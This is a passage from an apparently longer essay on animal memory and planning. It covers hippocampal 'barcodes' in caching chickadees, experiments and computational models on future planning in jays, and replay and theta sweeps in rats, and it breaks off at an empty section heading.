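Behaviour shows that a bird has kept some information about a cache, but not what form the information takes. Chettih, Mackevicius and colleagues (2024), in *Barcoding of episodic memories in the hippocampus of a food-caching bird*, recorded neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region that black-capped chickadees need to find their caches, while the birds hid and retrieved sunflower seeds. The arena was 76 centimetres square and had 128 sites, each a small cavity under a rubber flap. In a typical session a bird made around a hundred caches and about as many retrievals. It also "checked" many sites by lifting the flap without adding or taking anything.

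Most excitatory neurons fell silent during most caches. A typical neuron fired above its average rate during only 7% of caches, but often exceptionally strongly when it did. Different neurons fired strongly during different caches, so each cache had its own sparse pattern across the population. Many of these neurons were also place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular location. The researchers subtracted this place activity and the average response to caching, and called what remained a barcode.

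The similarity measure is scaled so that two ordinary visits to one site score 1. Activity during a retrieval scored 3.0 against the barcode from the same site. When a bird landed at the site without lifting the flap, the score was only 0.55. For retrievals at a neighbouring site, about 5 centimetres away, it was 0.25, although place cells respond similarly at both sites.

A barcode seems to represent a single caching event, not just a movement common to hiding and retrieving a seed, such as lifting the flap at a site. If it represented only that movement, every cache at one site should have had the same barcode. The barcodes of successive caches at a site were similar but not identical, and they grew less alike as more caches came between them. The barcode during a retrieval also matched that of the cache just before it better than those of earlier or later caches at that site, even after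 delays of up to 45 minutes.

A researcher outside the team told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that it is less clear whether a barcode carries the "when" of that event. A barcode that distinguishes two events could serve as a timestamp only if the bird could also work out from it how long ago each happened. The same researcher wanted to know whether reactivating a barcode makes a successful retrieval more likely. Chettih and colleagues recorded barcodes but did not alter them, so their study does not show that the birds rely on them.

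### How a network could produce barcodes

Two sites 5 centimetres apart produce nearly the same place activity, and the brain somehow has to turn this into two unrelated patterns. Fang, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus*, built a recurrent network, one whose units feed back into each other, that does this. Apart from a signal for the seed, its activity follows the rule

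change in v = −g·v + r·J·x + p

v is the internal voltage of each unit, and x is its firing rate, which equals v when v is positive and is otherwise zero. The input p represents the bird's position and changes smoothly from one place to the next. J contains the connection strengths between units, which start out random. g is a leak that increases with total activity, which keeps the activity from growing without limit. The factor r switches the connections between units on or off.

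When the simulated bird visits a site, r is 0 and the network reproduces the place input. When the bird caches or retrieves food, r is 1 and activity circulates through the random connections. The dynamics are chaotic, so small differences grow and neighbouring positions produce very different activity patterns. If the random connections are too weak, these patterns stay similar, and if they are too strong, the activity no longer reflects position. At intermediate strengths, the same units carry both a place code and a barcode, as in the chickadees.

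To store a cache, the model strengthens the connections between units that are active at the same time. This links the barcode to the place and to the presence of a seed. When the bird comes back, the place input partly matches the stored pattern, and the network settles into the full pattern, including the barcode and the seed.

Fang and colleagues tested what the barcodes contribute by removing them. Suppose the bird has hidden seeds at sites 1 and 3 of a row and left site 2 empty. The full model correctly indicates that site 2 is empty. Without barcodes, the memories of sites 1 and 3 overlap so much that they merge, and the model indicates a seed at site 2 as well. It may also lose all memory of a third cache much further away.

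Barcodes alone are not enough either. When the researchers removed the similarity between neighbouring positions, the model could still determine whether its current site held a seed, but it could no longer find the nearest cache from somewhere else. The full model could, especially with a stronger "seed" signal, which widened the search without blending the memories. Such a network could therefore recall a cache from a distance. However, the researchers set the strength of the signal themselves, and they did not model repeated caches at one site, which provide the evidence that barcodes belong to single events.

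### Does the bird remember before it arrives?

In the chickadees, the match with the earlier barcode began to rise about 250 milliseconds before the beak touched the flap. A bird usually started to work on the flap within 100 milliseconds of landing, so the barcode came back as the bird reached the site or once it was there, too late to have guided the journey. Chettih and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown barcodes to be a general mechanism of recall, because a bird must also remember caches when deciding where to go next.

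In *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?*, a comment on the barcode study, Smulders and Cheng (2025) argue that the timing fits cued recall better than free recall. Cued recall is prompted by something present, as when meeting a neighbour reminds someone of a borrowed ladder, while free recall happens without such a prompt. On their reading, a chickadee may not remember that it has hidden a seed somewhere until it sees the site. This would suit birds that store food where they regularly forage, since they will come across their caches anyway.

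Cued recall differs from familiarity, the sense of having met something before. In *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations*, Smulders, Douglas and colleagues (2023) concluded from the pattern of coal tits' correct and mistaken searches that the birds relied mainly on familiarity. But familiarity cannot easily explain why a retrieval matches one particular cache better than others at the same site. Smulders and Cheng now favour cued recall, partly because a computer model by Cheng and a colleague had used cued recall alone to produce the pattern thought to indicate familiarity, provided the remembered items were very similar, as cache sites in laboratories usually are.

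In Gärdenfors's terms, a memory that only the site can trigger is a cued representation. It can have great response breadth, and the result of the cricket experiment would still hold. But it would depend too much on stimuli for a planner to use it when comparing places it cannot see.

Smulders and Cheng point out that the recordings do not rule out free recall. Chettih and colleagues aligned their data to the moment of contact and averaged over many events. If a bird remembered a cache 3 seconds before one retrieval and 12 seconds before another, the average would hide both memories. The arena was also so small that a bird could in principle see every site from anywhere in it, whereas marsh tits in the wild leave at least 2 metres between caches.

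To find free recall, researchers would have to search the period before each retrieval, perhaps 20 seconds, for a moment when that cache's barcode returned. The bird should not be looking at the site at that moment, and preferably should be unable to see it. Showing that the barcode predicted which of several caches the bird went to next would also help, since a pattern that returned at random would be no use for choosing a destination.

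No published recording appears to have met this standard yet. The closest is Payne and Aronov (2025), *Remote activation of place codes by gaze in a highly visual animal*. Chickadees move their eyes very little within the head, so the researchers could infer where a bird was looking from its head position. The bird sat in the middle of an arena and looked at four feeders until a light showed which one held food. Many place cells fired both when the bird was at a feeder and when it only looked at that feeder from the centre. Of the cells that strongly preferred one feeder in each situation, 95% preferred the same feeder in both.

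Part of this activity began before the head started to turn, so it was not just a response to the new view. When the same feeder provided food six times in a row, the early activity also differed according to whether the bird could expect the light. The chickadee hippocampus can evidently represent a place where the bird is not, partly from internal information.

But the birds in this experiment had not hidden any food, and Payne and Aronov did not look for barcodes. The activity was also closely tied to gaze, and they leave open whether birds, like rats, can sometimes represent distant places independently of what they see. In The Transmitter's *Gazing at a location from afar activates place cells in chickadees*, Payne says a next step is to relate the gaze activity to the activity during caching and retrieval. If barcodes returned whenever a bird looked across the arena at one of its caches,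 the bird would be remembering the cache before it arrived, but seeing the site would still be the cue.

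## Storing food for a need not yet felt

A jay that passes over its stale crickets is using its memory of food it has already hidden. When a jay hides food, the benefit is hours or months away, and by then the bird may want something it does not want now. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can anticipate and prepare for a future event that involves a need they do not have at present. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, traces the hypothesis to the psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler. A thirsty animal may walk a long way to water, but on this view an animal that has just drunk its fill would never prepare for tomorrow's thirst.

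Hoarding alone does not refute the hypothesis. Milius, in *Bird Plans*, points out that geese fly south as winter approaches without necessarily planning to, and caching could be a similar response to a cue. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (Thom and Clayton, 2014) describes separate drives to eat and to cache in scrub-jays, and the drive to cache persists even when the birds get nothing back. Evidence of foresight therefore has to come from whether a bird's choices of what to store and where suit a need that it will only have later.

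### Rooms with and without breakfast

Raby, Alexis, Dickinson and Clayton published a test of this kind in 2007, with eight western scrub-jays. For six days running, the experimenters took away a bird's food overnight and in the morning gave the bird access to one of two rooms. One room always held breakfast, and in the other the bird went without food for two hours. The bird spent three mornings in each room and could eat freely for the rest of every day. According to National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future*, the food during these six days was powdered, so the bird could eat it but not store it.

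On the sixth evening, the experimenters gave each jay whole nuts and opened both rooms. This was its only chance to cache in the experiment. The jays put about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast as in the other.

In a second experiment, both rooms had breakfast, but one always offered peanuts and the other kibble, a dry pet food. When the jays could finally store both foods, they put more peanuts in the kibble room and more kibble in the peanut room. In Science News Explores' *A meal plan for birds*, the psychologist Sara Shettleworth called these experiments the first tests in any animal to meet the definition of planning. She later suggested a way jays could pass them without planning.

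The result is hard to attribute to learning because there was only one caching session. The jays had never stored food in the hungry room before, so they could not have learned that doing so was useful. But the experiment did not test whether they would store food for a future appetite that conflicted with a present one. The birds had eaten during the day and were probably not very hungry by evening, though they may still have wanted the nuts.

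### Wanting peanuts later but not now

Specific satiety, the method used with the two-lever rats, can make the two appetites conflict. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton used it with scrub-jays, also in 2007, and Thom and Clayton summarise the procedure. A jay ate its fill of one food, say peanuts, and could then cache both peanuts and kibble. Before it recovered its caches, it ate its fill of kibble, so it would then want peanuts.

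On the first trial the birds cached less of the food they had just eaten, as the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis predicts. On the second and third trials they switched to caching the food they would want at recovery, even though they had just eaten plenty of it.

According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis, who also doubted the worm experiment, objected that the jays did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable. This is hard to reconcile with Thom and Clayton's description of a switch, unless the birds mainly stored less of the food they would not want. A bird could learn to do that just by being disappointed with the food when it recovers it.

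Cheke and Clayton extended the work to Eurasian jays in 2012. They compared each bird with itself, whereas Correia's team had compared separate groups. The jays cached food for two different future appetites. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) reports that squirrel monkeys have provided for a need they did not currently have, while rats and rhesus macaques appear to fail.

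### Two explanations without foresight

The change after the first trial suggests one rival explanation. When a jay that wants peanuts finds some in its cache, it may recall having put them there, and the reward may make it more likely to cache peanuts again. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, call this the Mnemonic Association Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the bird must still remember what it cached, where and when, and connect the reward with something it did much earlier, but it doesn't have to anticipate a future need.

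Such learning at recovery would explain the satiety experiments of both Correia and Cheke, whose birds recovered food between caching sessions, but it cannot explain Raby's results, because her birds had recovered nothing when they chose.

Shettleworth suggested that jays may tend to store a food in places where they have not found it before, which would spread each food more evenly. Amodio and colleagues call this compensatory caching. A bird that spreads its foods would lose less to a thief that raids only one kind. Observers watching wild American crows at walnut trees never saw them cache nuts near the trees, and the crows carried some nuts up to 2 kilometres away. Compensatory caching would lead a jay to put nuts in the room without breakfast, peanuts in the kibble room and kibble in the peanut room. It would not explain why the birds in the satiety experiments changed what they stored,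 since that change followed their appetites.

Learning at recovery and compensatory caching together explain all of these results. Foresight would explain them with a single ability, but it is not obviously the simpler explanation, because that ability is rare. Learning from reward is common among animals, and a habit of scattering food is not surprising in a species that lives by hoarding.

### Nine mornings in three compartments

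Amodio, Clayton and colleagues wanted a test in which a planner and a compensating bird would do opposite things. They gave Eurasian jays three compartments that opened off a central one. Every morning for nine days, a bird could enter one compartment for 15 minutes and eat one powdered food. The compartments followed a three-day cycle, while the food alternated daily between peanuts and macadamia nuts. As a result, the food a bird had usually found in a compartment was never the one due there on its next visit.

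For a bird that began with peanuts, the schedule worked out as follows.

| Compartment | Food on its three mornings | Food due on the next visit | Food a planner should store there | Food a compensating bird should favour there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | macadamias | peanuts | macadamias |
| Second | macadamias, peanuts, macadamias | peanuts | macadamias | peanuts |
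| Third | peanuts, macadamias, peanuts | macadamias | peanuts | macadamias |

A planner that thought only of the next morning would store peanuts in the first compartment and nothing elsewhere.

Three hours after the ninth morning session, the bird found a bowl of 25 whole peanuts and 25 macadamia halves in the central compartment, and a tray of sand-filled pots in each of the other three. It had 15 minutes to eat and cache as it liked.

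Nine jays took part, but only six reached this test. Two would not eat both foods in the preliminary trials, and the experimenters withdrew a third because it was agitated. Of the six, one cached nothing and another cached a single item. Caracas hid only peanuts and spread them fairly evenly among the compartments. Only Lisbon cached as a planner would, though it hid just seven items.

The researchers compared 13 statistical models of how the birds distributed their caches. A model in which each bird had its own food preferences and ignored the compartments received a probability of 0.997. The best version of the planning hypothesis received 0.0014, and the best version of compensatory caching received 0.00001. When the researchers excluded data from one bird, Lisbon, compensatory caching was more probable than planning, but its probability was still only 0.0002.

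The schedule may have been too hard to track, so a second experiment in 2018 used a single food and alternated it with an empty bowl. Six birds again completed the test. The probability was 0.72 for an even spread across the compartments, 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for planning. The data therefore favoured an even spread over planning by about 360 to 1, but over compensatory caching by only 4.5 to 1. Three birds spread their caches almost perfectly evenly, while two others, and to some extent a third, cached more where food had been scarce.

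Neither hypothesis did well, but the result is weaker evidence about Raby's experiment than these ratios suggest. Raby's jays learned a fixed arrangement over two hours in a room each morning, whereas the Eurasian jays' arrangement changed daily and each lesson lasted 15 minutes. Amodio and colleagues could not tell whether the birds had learned it. They also kept their birds as a group, so each jay could see others using the compartments. Raby's jays also had more reason to store food, because they had gone all night without any and faced two more hours of hunger. The Eurasian jays had been without their normal diet for about an hour and a half and faced 15 minutes beside an empty bowl, so even a bird that foresaw this perfectly would have had little reason to prepare for it.

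Other evidence suggests that jays may not keep track of such schedules when they cache. Thom and Clayton gave eight scrub-jays mealworms and three caching trays, which came back after 1, 25 and 49 hours. After eight trials the birds still showed no preference among the trays. In a second experiment, with a single tray, they cached an average of 5.2 worms when it came back after 7 minutes and 5.0 when it came back after 26 hours. A bird that foresaw the delay would have some reason to prefer the earlier tray, since mealworms spoil quickly and a longer delay gives thieves more time to find them. But the jays may not have learned when each tray would return, or may not have cared about the difference.

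Raby's result also did not replicate in another species, the Canada jay, as Veit, Browning and colleagues (2025) note in *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*. In the same kind of procedure, the Canada jays cached food where it was usually available, the opposite of what the scrub-jays had done. Neither foresight nor compensatory caching would produce that pattern.

### Simulated jays that do not plan

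Brea and colleagues addressed the dispute by simulating jays in the published experiments. Their main model has three modules, each of which they could switch off to see which results depended on it.

For each food, the hunger module tracks how much is in the simulated bird's stomach and how hungry the bird is for it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eating fills the stomach at once, but hunger falls gradually and climbs back towards 1 after the stomach empties. Because each food has its own hunger variable, the bird can be full of peanuts and still want kibble. This module alone reproduced five experiments on satiety.

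The memory module links the appearance and position of a tray to the food the bird hid there. As days pass, the link moves through seven layers of simulated neurons, so the layer that becomes active when the bird sees the tray again indicates how old the cache is. If the bird finds that crickets are rotten after three days, it becomes less inclined to search any tray that holds crickets of that age. This reproduces the jays' choices in the cricket experiment. Without the memory module, the model did much worse on the 11 memory experiments.

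The third module decides what to cache and where. The bird's preference for caching a given food in a given tray is

preference = caching weights for that food in that tray + v × current hunger for the food + a constant

with the total kept between 0 and 1. Here v sets how strongly hunger for that food affects caching. The weights record how well caching that food in trays of that appearance and position has turned out. When the bird searches for its cache, each weight w changes according to what it finds:

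- food missing: w falls by a × w
- food rotten: w falls by b × w
- food fresh: w rises by c × current appetite for the food × (1 − w)

The constants a, b and c set the speed of learning.

This last rule can produce the switch in the satiety experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights for peanuts and kibble both start at 0.4 and c is 0.5. At recovery the bird is full of kibble, so its appetite is 0.9 for peanuts and 0.1 for kibble. Finding fresh peanuts raises their weight by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6, to 0.67, while finding fresh kibble raises its weight by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6, to 0.43. At the next caching session the bird is full of peanuts again, which lowers its preference for caching them, but the extra weight they gained because it was hungry for them at the last recovery can more than offset this.

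Raby's jays had no recoveries to learn from, so the model needs another rule to explain their caching. Whenever the bird is very hungry for a food, the weights for caching that food at nearby sites slowly rise. Two hungry hours in the room without breakfast make the bird more inclined to store nuts there. In the peanut room, the bird soon loses its hunger for peanuts but stays hungry for kibble, so it becomes more inclined to store kibble there. This amounts to compensatory caching driven by hunger, and it is the least secure part of the model because Amodio and colleagues found little sign of compensatory caching when they tested Eurasian jays for it.

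For comparison, Brea and colleagues built a version that plans. It replaces the caching weights with a record of past events, which lists the trays the bird encountered, how hungry it was and what it found. Before caching, the simulated bird looks for past moments that resemble the present and replays up to six events that followed each one. It caches more readily if the replay leads to hunger or to fresh food at that tray, and less readily if it leads to missing or rotten food.

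The two versions can explain the same behaviour differently. In one experiment, jays hid worms in tray A, and researchers secretly moved them to tray B. After two such trials, the jays preferred to cache in B. In the first version, each failed search of A lowers the weight for A before the bird caches again. In the planning version, nothing changes until the bird is about to cache, when it replays the failed searches and avoids A.

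Across the 28 experiments, the planning version did no better than the version with caching weights. A model with neither did worse on the experiments that researchers had interpreted as evidence of planning.

### What an equal fit can show

The simulations reproduce the birds' behaviour with a mechanism simpler than foresight, which refutes the argument that nothing simpler could produce it. The simulated birds remember food they cannot see, and their hunger affects how they use that memory, so they can store and use information fairly flexibly without planning. Researchers who want to show that jays plan will need results that this model cannot reproduce.

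But the simpler model's success does not show that real jays work the same way, since results that two models fit equally well give no reason to prefer either. The planning model is also only one possible planner, as Brea and colleagues acknowledge. It replays recorded events in order, whereas a bird that plans might combine parts of several memories or imagine something it had never encountered. Brea and colleagues have not found a simple neural circuit that could carry out the replay and planning. This may count slightly against their planning model as a description of a brain, but not against planning in general.

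The fit to the 28 experiments is also looser than it may seem, because Brea and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters separately for each one. When they used one set of parameters for all of them, their models could not capture how much the results varied, perhaps because of seasonal or other unrecorded effects.

The simulations do show that studies with few birds can give unreliable results. With the same number of birds as in the original studies, the main model reproduced the key pattern of significant and non-significant results only about half the time. With ten times as many, it did so 85 to 90% of the time. Brea and colleagues therefore suggest that the Canada jay study, with six birds, may have been too small. That could easily explain a missing effect. It is a weaker explanation for why the birds cached mostly in the wrong place, although with six birds that could also happen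 by chance.

### Saving a tool for later

Tests with tools avoid the complication of an inborn drive to hoard food. Boyle and Brown describe a study in which chimpanzees and orangutans chose tools that they could use later, in another room, to get a reward. They sometimes chose the tool over an immediate reward. Zentall counts results with apes, ravens and scrub-jays as evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

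The associative explanation is that a tool which has repeatedly led to food becomes attractive in itself, so an ape could pick it up, and even prefer it to a small treat, without thinking about the next room. Davies and Clayton say the ape studies lacked adequate controls for such simple explanations. Brea and colleagues note that model-free learning can explain tool-use experiments with both apes and corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays.

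Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, designed a test that crows could not pass just by choosing a generally attractive tool. Clayton and Suddendorf, who had disagreed about whether animals can imagine the future, both worked on the study. The crows first learned to get food from three devices, one that needed a stick, one a hook and one a stone. They then learned a sequence in which a crow saw the stick device with food in it, chose among five objects in another compartment five minutes later, and returned to the device ten minutes after that.

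In training, the stick was always the right choice in this sequence. In the test, the crows saw one of the other devices instead, so they had to reject the object that had earned them the most food. Veit and colleagues report that the crows succeeded.

A fixed preference for the stick cannot explain this. A crow might still succeed by choosing the tool it had learned to pair with the device it saw last, without representing its return to the device. It would need to remember something out of sight and use that memory flexibly, but it would not need to evaluate a future action. Tool tests like these also do not address the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis very directly, because the animal may already want the food when it chooses the tool.

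### A test that could separate the accounts

A better caching experiment would combine three features that earlier studies used separately. The birds should have no chance to recover food before the test, as in Raby's experiment, which would rule out learning at recovery. They should be sated on the food when they store it, as in Correia's. And they should not be able to predict where they will next need food from what they have usually experienced in a place, as in the study by Amodio and colleagues.

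One way to do this would be to have a jay spend two hungry hours every morning in one of two rooms, equally often in each, and to indicate which room with a red or blue light the evening before. Both rooms would then have the same history of hunger, so a compensating bird should spread its nuts evenly between them, as should a simulated bird with the caching weights that Brea and colleagues describe. A planner should put more nuts in the room that the light indicates.

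The light might also draw a bird towards a room for reasons other than planning, so a second group should see the same lights but find breakfast in both rooms. A bird that plans would then have little reason to favour either room. The experimenters could check whether the birds understood the lights by recording which door they waited at in the morning. Without this check, an even spread of nuts would be as hard to interpret as it was in the Eurasian jays.

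Amodio and colleagues also recommend testing each bird several times, or choosing situations in which the competing hypotheses predict large differences. Repeated tests in which the birds never recover their food may be feasible in scrub-jays, because they keep caching even when they get nothing back, though a bird that planned might eventually learn that it never gets its food back. Brea and colleagues suggest simulating an experiment before running it, to estimate how many birds it needs. They also propose an experiment that they expect to distinguish their planning model from the one without planning using a moderate number of birds.

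## Trying out routes before taking them

An animal choosing a route often learns within seconds whether it chose well, whereas a jay may wait days to benefit from a nut it has stored. Experimenters can block a familiar path or open a new one and watch what the animal does first, before it can learn by trial and error. In the four-room maze, only the model-based chooser went the right way on its first attempt after the door closed.

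### Detours and shortcuts

In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik gave rats a maze with three paths to food. The short and middle-length paths shared their last stretch, and the longest path was separate. Rats learned to prefer the paths in order of length. When a block was placed early on the short path, they went back and took the middle one. When the block was on the shared stretch, most of them went back and took the longest path without trying the middle one. A rat that had learned only a ranking of paths would have tried the middle one next, so the rats seemed to know that the block closed both. But the maze was raised and had no walls, so they may have seen this from where they stood. Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success.

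In 1946, Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish tested whether rats would take a shortcut to food. They trained rats to cross a round table and follow a single alley through several turns to the food. Then they blocked the alley and opened 18 straight paths that fanned out from the table. The most popular path, taken by about 36% of the rats, ended close to where the food had been. However, a lamp had shone near the food during training and was still there during the test, so the rats could have found that path by heading for the light. Several later experiments without such a beacon found no preference for the shortcut.

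Even a rat that ignored the lamp might have known only the direction of the food. It would then be representing something out of sight, but it could use that knowledge without comparing routes.

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt other spiders. In 1997 Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson placed them on a raised perch from which they could see prey and two walkways, only one of which led to the prey. To reach either walkway, the spiders had to climb down to the floor, where they could no longer see the prey. They usually took the correct walkway, even when they first had to walk away from the prey. They had not tried either route before, so they must have chosen from what they saw on the perch and kept some record of the choice on the way down.

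The record may have been quite simple. Tarsitano and Richard Andrew later tracked the spiders' gaze, which moved along the walkways and came to concentrate on the one without a gap. A spider could follow an unbroken line with its eyes, remember where the line reached the ground, and go there. With this rule, it could pick a good route before moving, without having to predict what would happen if it took the other one.

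In 2020 Sivan Toledo, Ran Nathan and colleagues reported on 172 wild Egyptian fruit bats that they had tracked with small radio tags in Israel's Hula Valley over four years. The bats flew long, straight lines to particular trees, often took shortcuts between them, and seldom searched at random. The team's simulations were evidence against the bats using several strategies that do not need a map. A bat that takes a shortcut must know roughly where two places are relative to each other. But flight paths alone can't show whether it considers several trees or routes before it sets off.

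### How a path is decoded from firing

Recordings from the hippocampus can show which places an animal's brain represents while the animal stays still. They rely on place cells, each of which fires most in a particular area, called its place field. *Is there a pilot in the brain?* (Poucet, Chaillan and colleagues, 2015) reviews evidence that these cells respond to more than what the animal sees. If experimenters turn off the lights while a rat runs in a familiar room, the cells keep firing in their usual places because the rat also tracks its own movements. Errors in this tracking build up if the rat has too few outside cues to correct them.

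To decode a path, researchers first record how often each cell fires at each point while the animal runs. They then take a short burst of firing during a pause, divide it into windows of perhaps 10 milliseconds, and calculate which place best explains the spikes in each window. Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018), in *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, describe the usual method, which applies Bayes' rule and treats all places as equally likely beforehand:

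probability of place x ∝ f₁(x)^n₁ × f₂(x)^n₂ × … × exp(−τ × [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …])

Here f₁(x) is the first cell's average firing rate at place x, n₁ is the number of spikes it fired in the window, and τ is the window's length. Suppose one cell averages 20 spikes a second at the left end of a track and 2 at the right end, and a second cell does the reverse. If the first cell fires once in a window and the second does not fire, the left end is ten times as probable as the right. With a hundred cells, the method can often locate the represented place to within several centimetres.

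If the most probable place moves steadily along the track from one window to the next, the burst may represent a path. Chance can also produce such a sequence, so researchers shuffle the data, for example by swapping the cells' identities at least a hundred times, and check whether the real sequence fits a path better than the shuffled ones do. Some shuffling methods assume that cells are more independent than they are, which leads researchers to count too many bursts as replay.

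Replay, one of the two most studied patterns, occurs while the animal is still or asleep, usually together with a sharp-wave ripple, a brief and very fast oscillation in the hippocampus. A typical replay lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and covers a path about 20 times faster than the animal ran it. It can run forwards or backwards, and it can trace a path far from the animal or even in another enclosure. It represents a sequence of places, unlike a chickadee's barcode, which belongs to a single cache.

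Forward sweeps occur mostly while the animal is moving. They follow the theta rhythm, which cycles 6 to 12 times a second. Within each cycle, cells with place fields at or just behind the animal fire first, followed by cells with fields ahead of it. Sweeps are a natural candidate for look-ahead because they extend to places the animal has not yet reached.

### Sweeps at a junction

Rats sometimes pause at a junction and look from side to side. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded hippocampal activity while rats did this in a maze with a series of T-junctions. The position decoded from this activity matched the rat's actual position most of the time, but during pauses at a decision point it swept ahead of the rat and down the available paths. In one recorded pause, the sweep was clearest between 120 and 280 milliseconds.

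The rat's brain was representing places it could go next, which is one part of look-ahead. But a sweep down the left arm might occur because the rat is looking left or has often run that way. To be part of a plan, the sweep would also have to lead the rat to assess what lies at the end of the arm, and that assessment would have to affect which way it turns.

Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that such activity does not depend on a pause. As rats ran towards a fork, their hippocampal firing switched between representing one upcoming path and the other 8 times a second. A rat could hardly look down each path in turn that quickly. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger as the rats approached the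 fork, but did not appear to control directly which path they took.

Sweeps could play a role in planning even when they don't match the animal's choice, because a system that compares two options has to represent both, including the one it rejects. But this makes the planning hypothesis harder to test, because almost any pattern of sweeps would be compatible with some comparison happening elsewhere in the brain.

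### Sequences that lead to a remembered goal

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, looked for a closer link with behaviour. Four rats searched for liquid chocolate in an open arena 2 metres square with 36 wells. The chocolate alternated between an unpredictable well and a "home" well, which stayed the same all day and changed daily. For the first 19 trials of each day, the rat set off for home from a different well every time, so it could not be repeating a learned route.

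The researchers recorded up to 250 cells at once and identified 2,028 sequences during pauses. These lasted about a tenth of a second on average and traced paths of 40 centimetres to 2 metres. When a rat was away from home, its sequences tended to run from its location towards the home well, and they matched the path it was about to take much better than the one it had just taken. This was also true in the first 19 trials. The rats were not especially likely to be facing home or their future path at the time, so the sequences did not simply cover whatever was in front of the rats.

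When a rat went somewhere other than the home well, its sequences matched that path too, with less representation of the home well. The activity therefore seems related to where the rat was going on that occasion, and not just to how rewarding home had been. The recordings can't show whether the sequence helps the rat choose a route or the hippocampus reflects a choice the rat has already made.

Two later studies also found signs of an animal's destination before it set out. In *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats*, Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2022) could predict where a rat would go, and by what path, from its hippocampal firing in the last 5 seconds before it entered the arena. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reports sequences that differed by destination in the 3 seconds before an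 animal moved.

A planner should also be able to represent a route it has never taken. Anoopum Gupta and colleagues recorded rats in a figure-eight maze, where they always ran up the central stem and turned left or right at the top. IGERT's *Hippocampal Replay Isn't Just Rehearsal* reports that some replays traced a shortcut across the top that no rat had run. These replays joined a reversed sequence heading towards the stem to a forward sequence leading away from it. The rats had been to every part of the shortcut, so the replays combined familiar pieces in a new order, as Danón's fourth grade of decoupling requires.

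Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, tested places that rats had seen but never entered. Four rats ran along the stem of a T-shaped track while a transparent barrier kept them out of both arms. The experimenters then put food in one arm, where the rats could see it but not reach it, and let them rest for at least an hour. They removed the barrier only after this rest, and then recorded which place cells, out of a total of 212, fired along each arm and in what order.

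The order of firing during the earlier rest matched the baited arm in 120 of 1,628 bursts (7.37%), when about 79 matches were expected by chance. It matched the other arm in 73 of 1,657 bursts (4.41%), which is close to chance. In a rest period before the rats had seen the track, matches to the arm that would later hold food were also no more frequent than chance. All four rats turned first towards the baited arm once they could choose.

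The excess is small but consistent, at about 40 bursts across four animals. Referees' comments published with *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* raised two difficulties. First, backward sequences were as common as forward ones, whereas a rat imagining its way to the food should favour forward ones. Second, other researchers had reported sequences for places that animals had not seen, which suggests that cells may fire in ready-made orders that the hippocampus later assigns to new places. Ready-made orders alone would not explain the difference between the arms, because the rats saw both arms and only the food distinguished them.

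### The Honeycomb maze

Rats usually face and run towards the place they want to reach, so it is difficult to tell whether a sweep points to the goal or just ahead. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, used recordings from a maze that separates these directions. The experimenters can raise and lower the maze's platforms. The rat waits on one platform for about 10 seconds, often turning round and scanning. Two neighbouring platforms then rise, and it steps onto one of them. It has to reach an unmarked goal by repeating these steps, and often neither platform lies straight towards the goal.

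The researchers decoded 137,651 sweeps from five rats, using about 105 place cells per rat. The sweeps pointed mainly towards the goal. The rat's direction of movement influenced them moderately, and its head direction only weakly. When a rat moved away from the goal, its sweeps ran backwards past its body. In four of the rats, the sweeps pointed more towards the new goal location than the old one after the experimenters moved the goal.

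Yu and colleagues also compared sweeps in the last 5 seconds of waiting before correct choices, when the rat chose the platform nearer the goal (24,200 sweeps), and before incorrect ones (7,938 sweeps). The rats made more mistakes far from the goal, so the researchers corrected for distance. After this correction, sweeps pointed more consistently to the goal before correct choices than before incorrect ones (p = 0.03 in a one-sided test on five animals). Sweep direction was unrelated to the direction the rat moved next.

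This is good evidence of a decoupled representation, because the goal was unmarked, the sweeps were largely independent of what the rat was facing and doing, and knowing the goal's direction could help the rat choose between any two platforms. It is weaker evidence of planning. During the wait the rat could not yet compare the platforms because it did not know which would rise, and a sweep straight towards the goal often crossed ground where there was no path. The activity was more like indicating the goal's direction than rehearsing the steps to reach it. Yu and colleagues call it planning, but in a broader sense.

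The same rats produced 537 replays while standing still, which also tended to run towards the goal. The rats had not often moved in that direction, so the replays were not just copies of recent journeys. Yu and colleagues suggest that sweeps strengthen the connections between cells with neighbouring fields, and that replay later links several sweeps into one longer path. If so, the word "replay" is slightly misleading, because the hippocampus would be repeating its own earlier sweeps rather than the animal's movements.

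### When replay does not predict the choice

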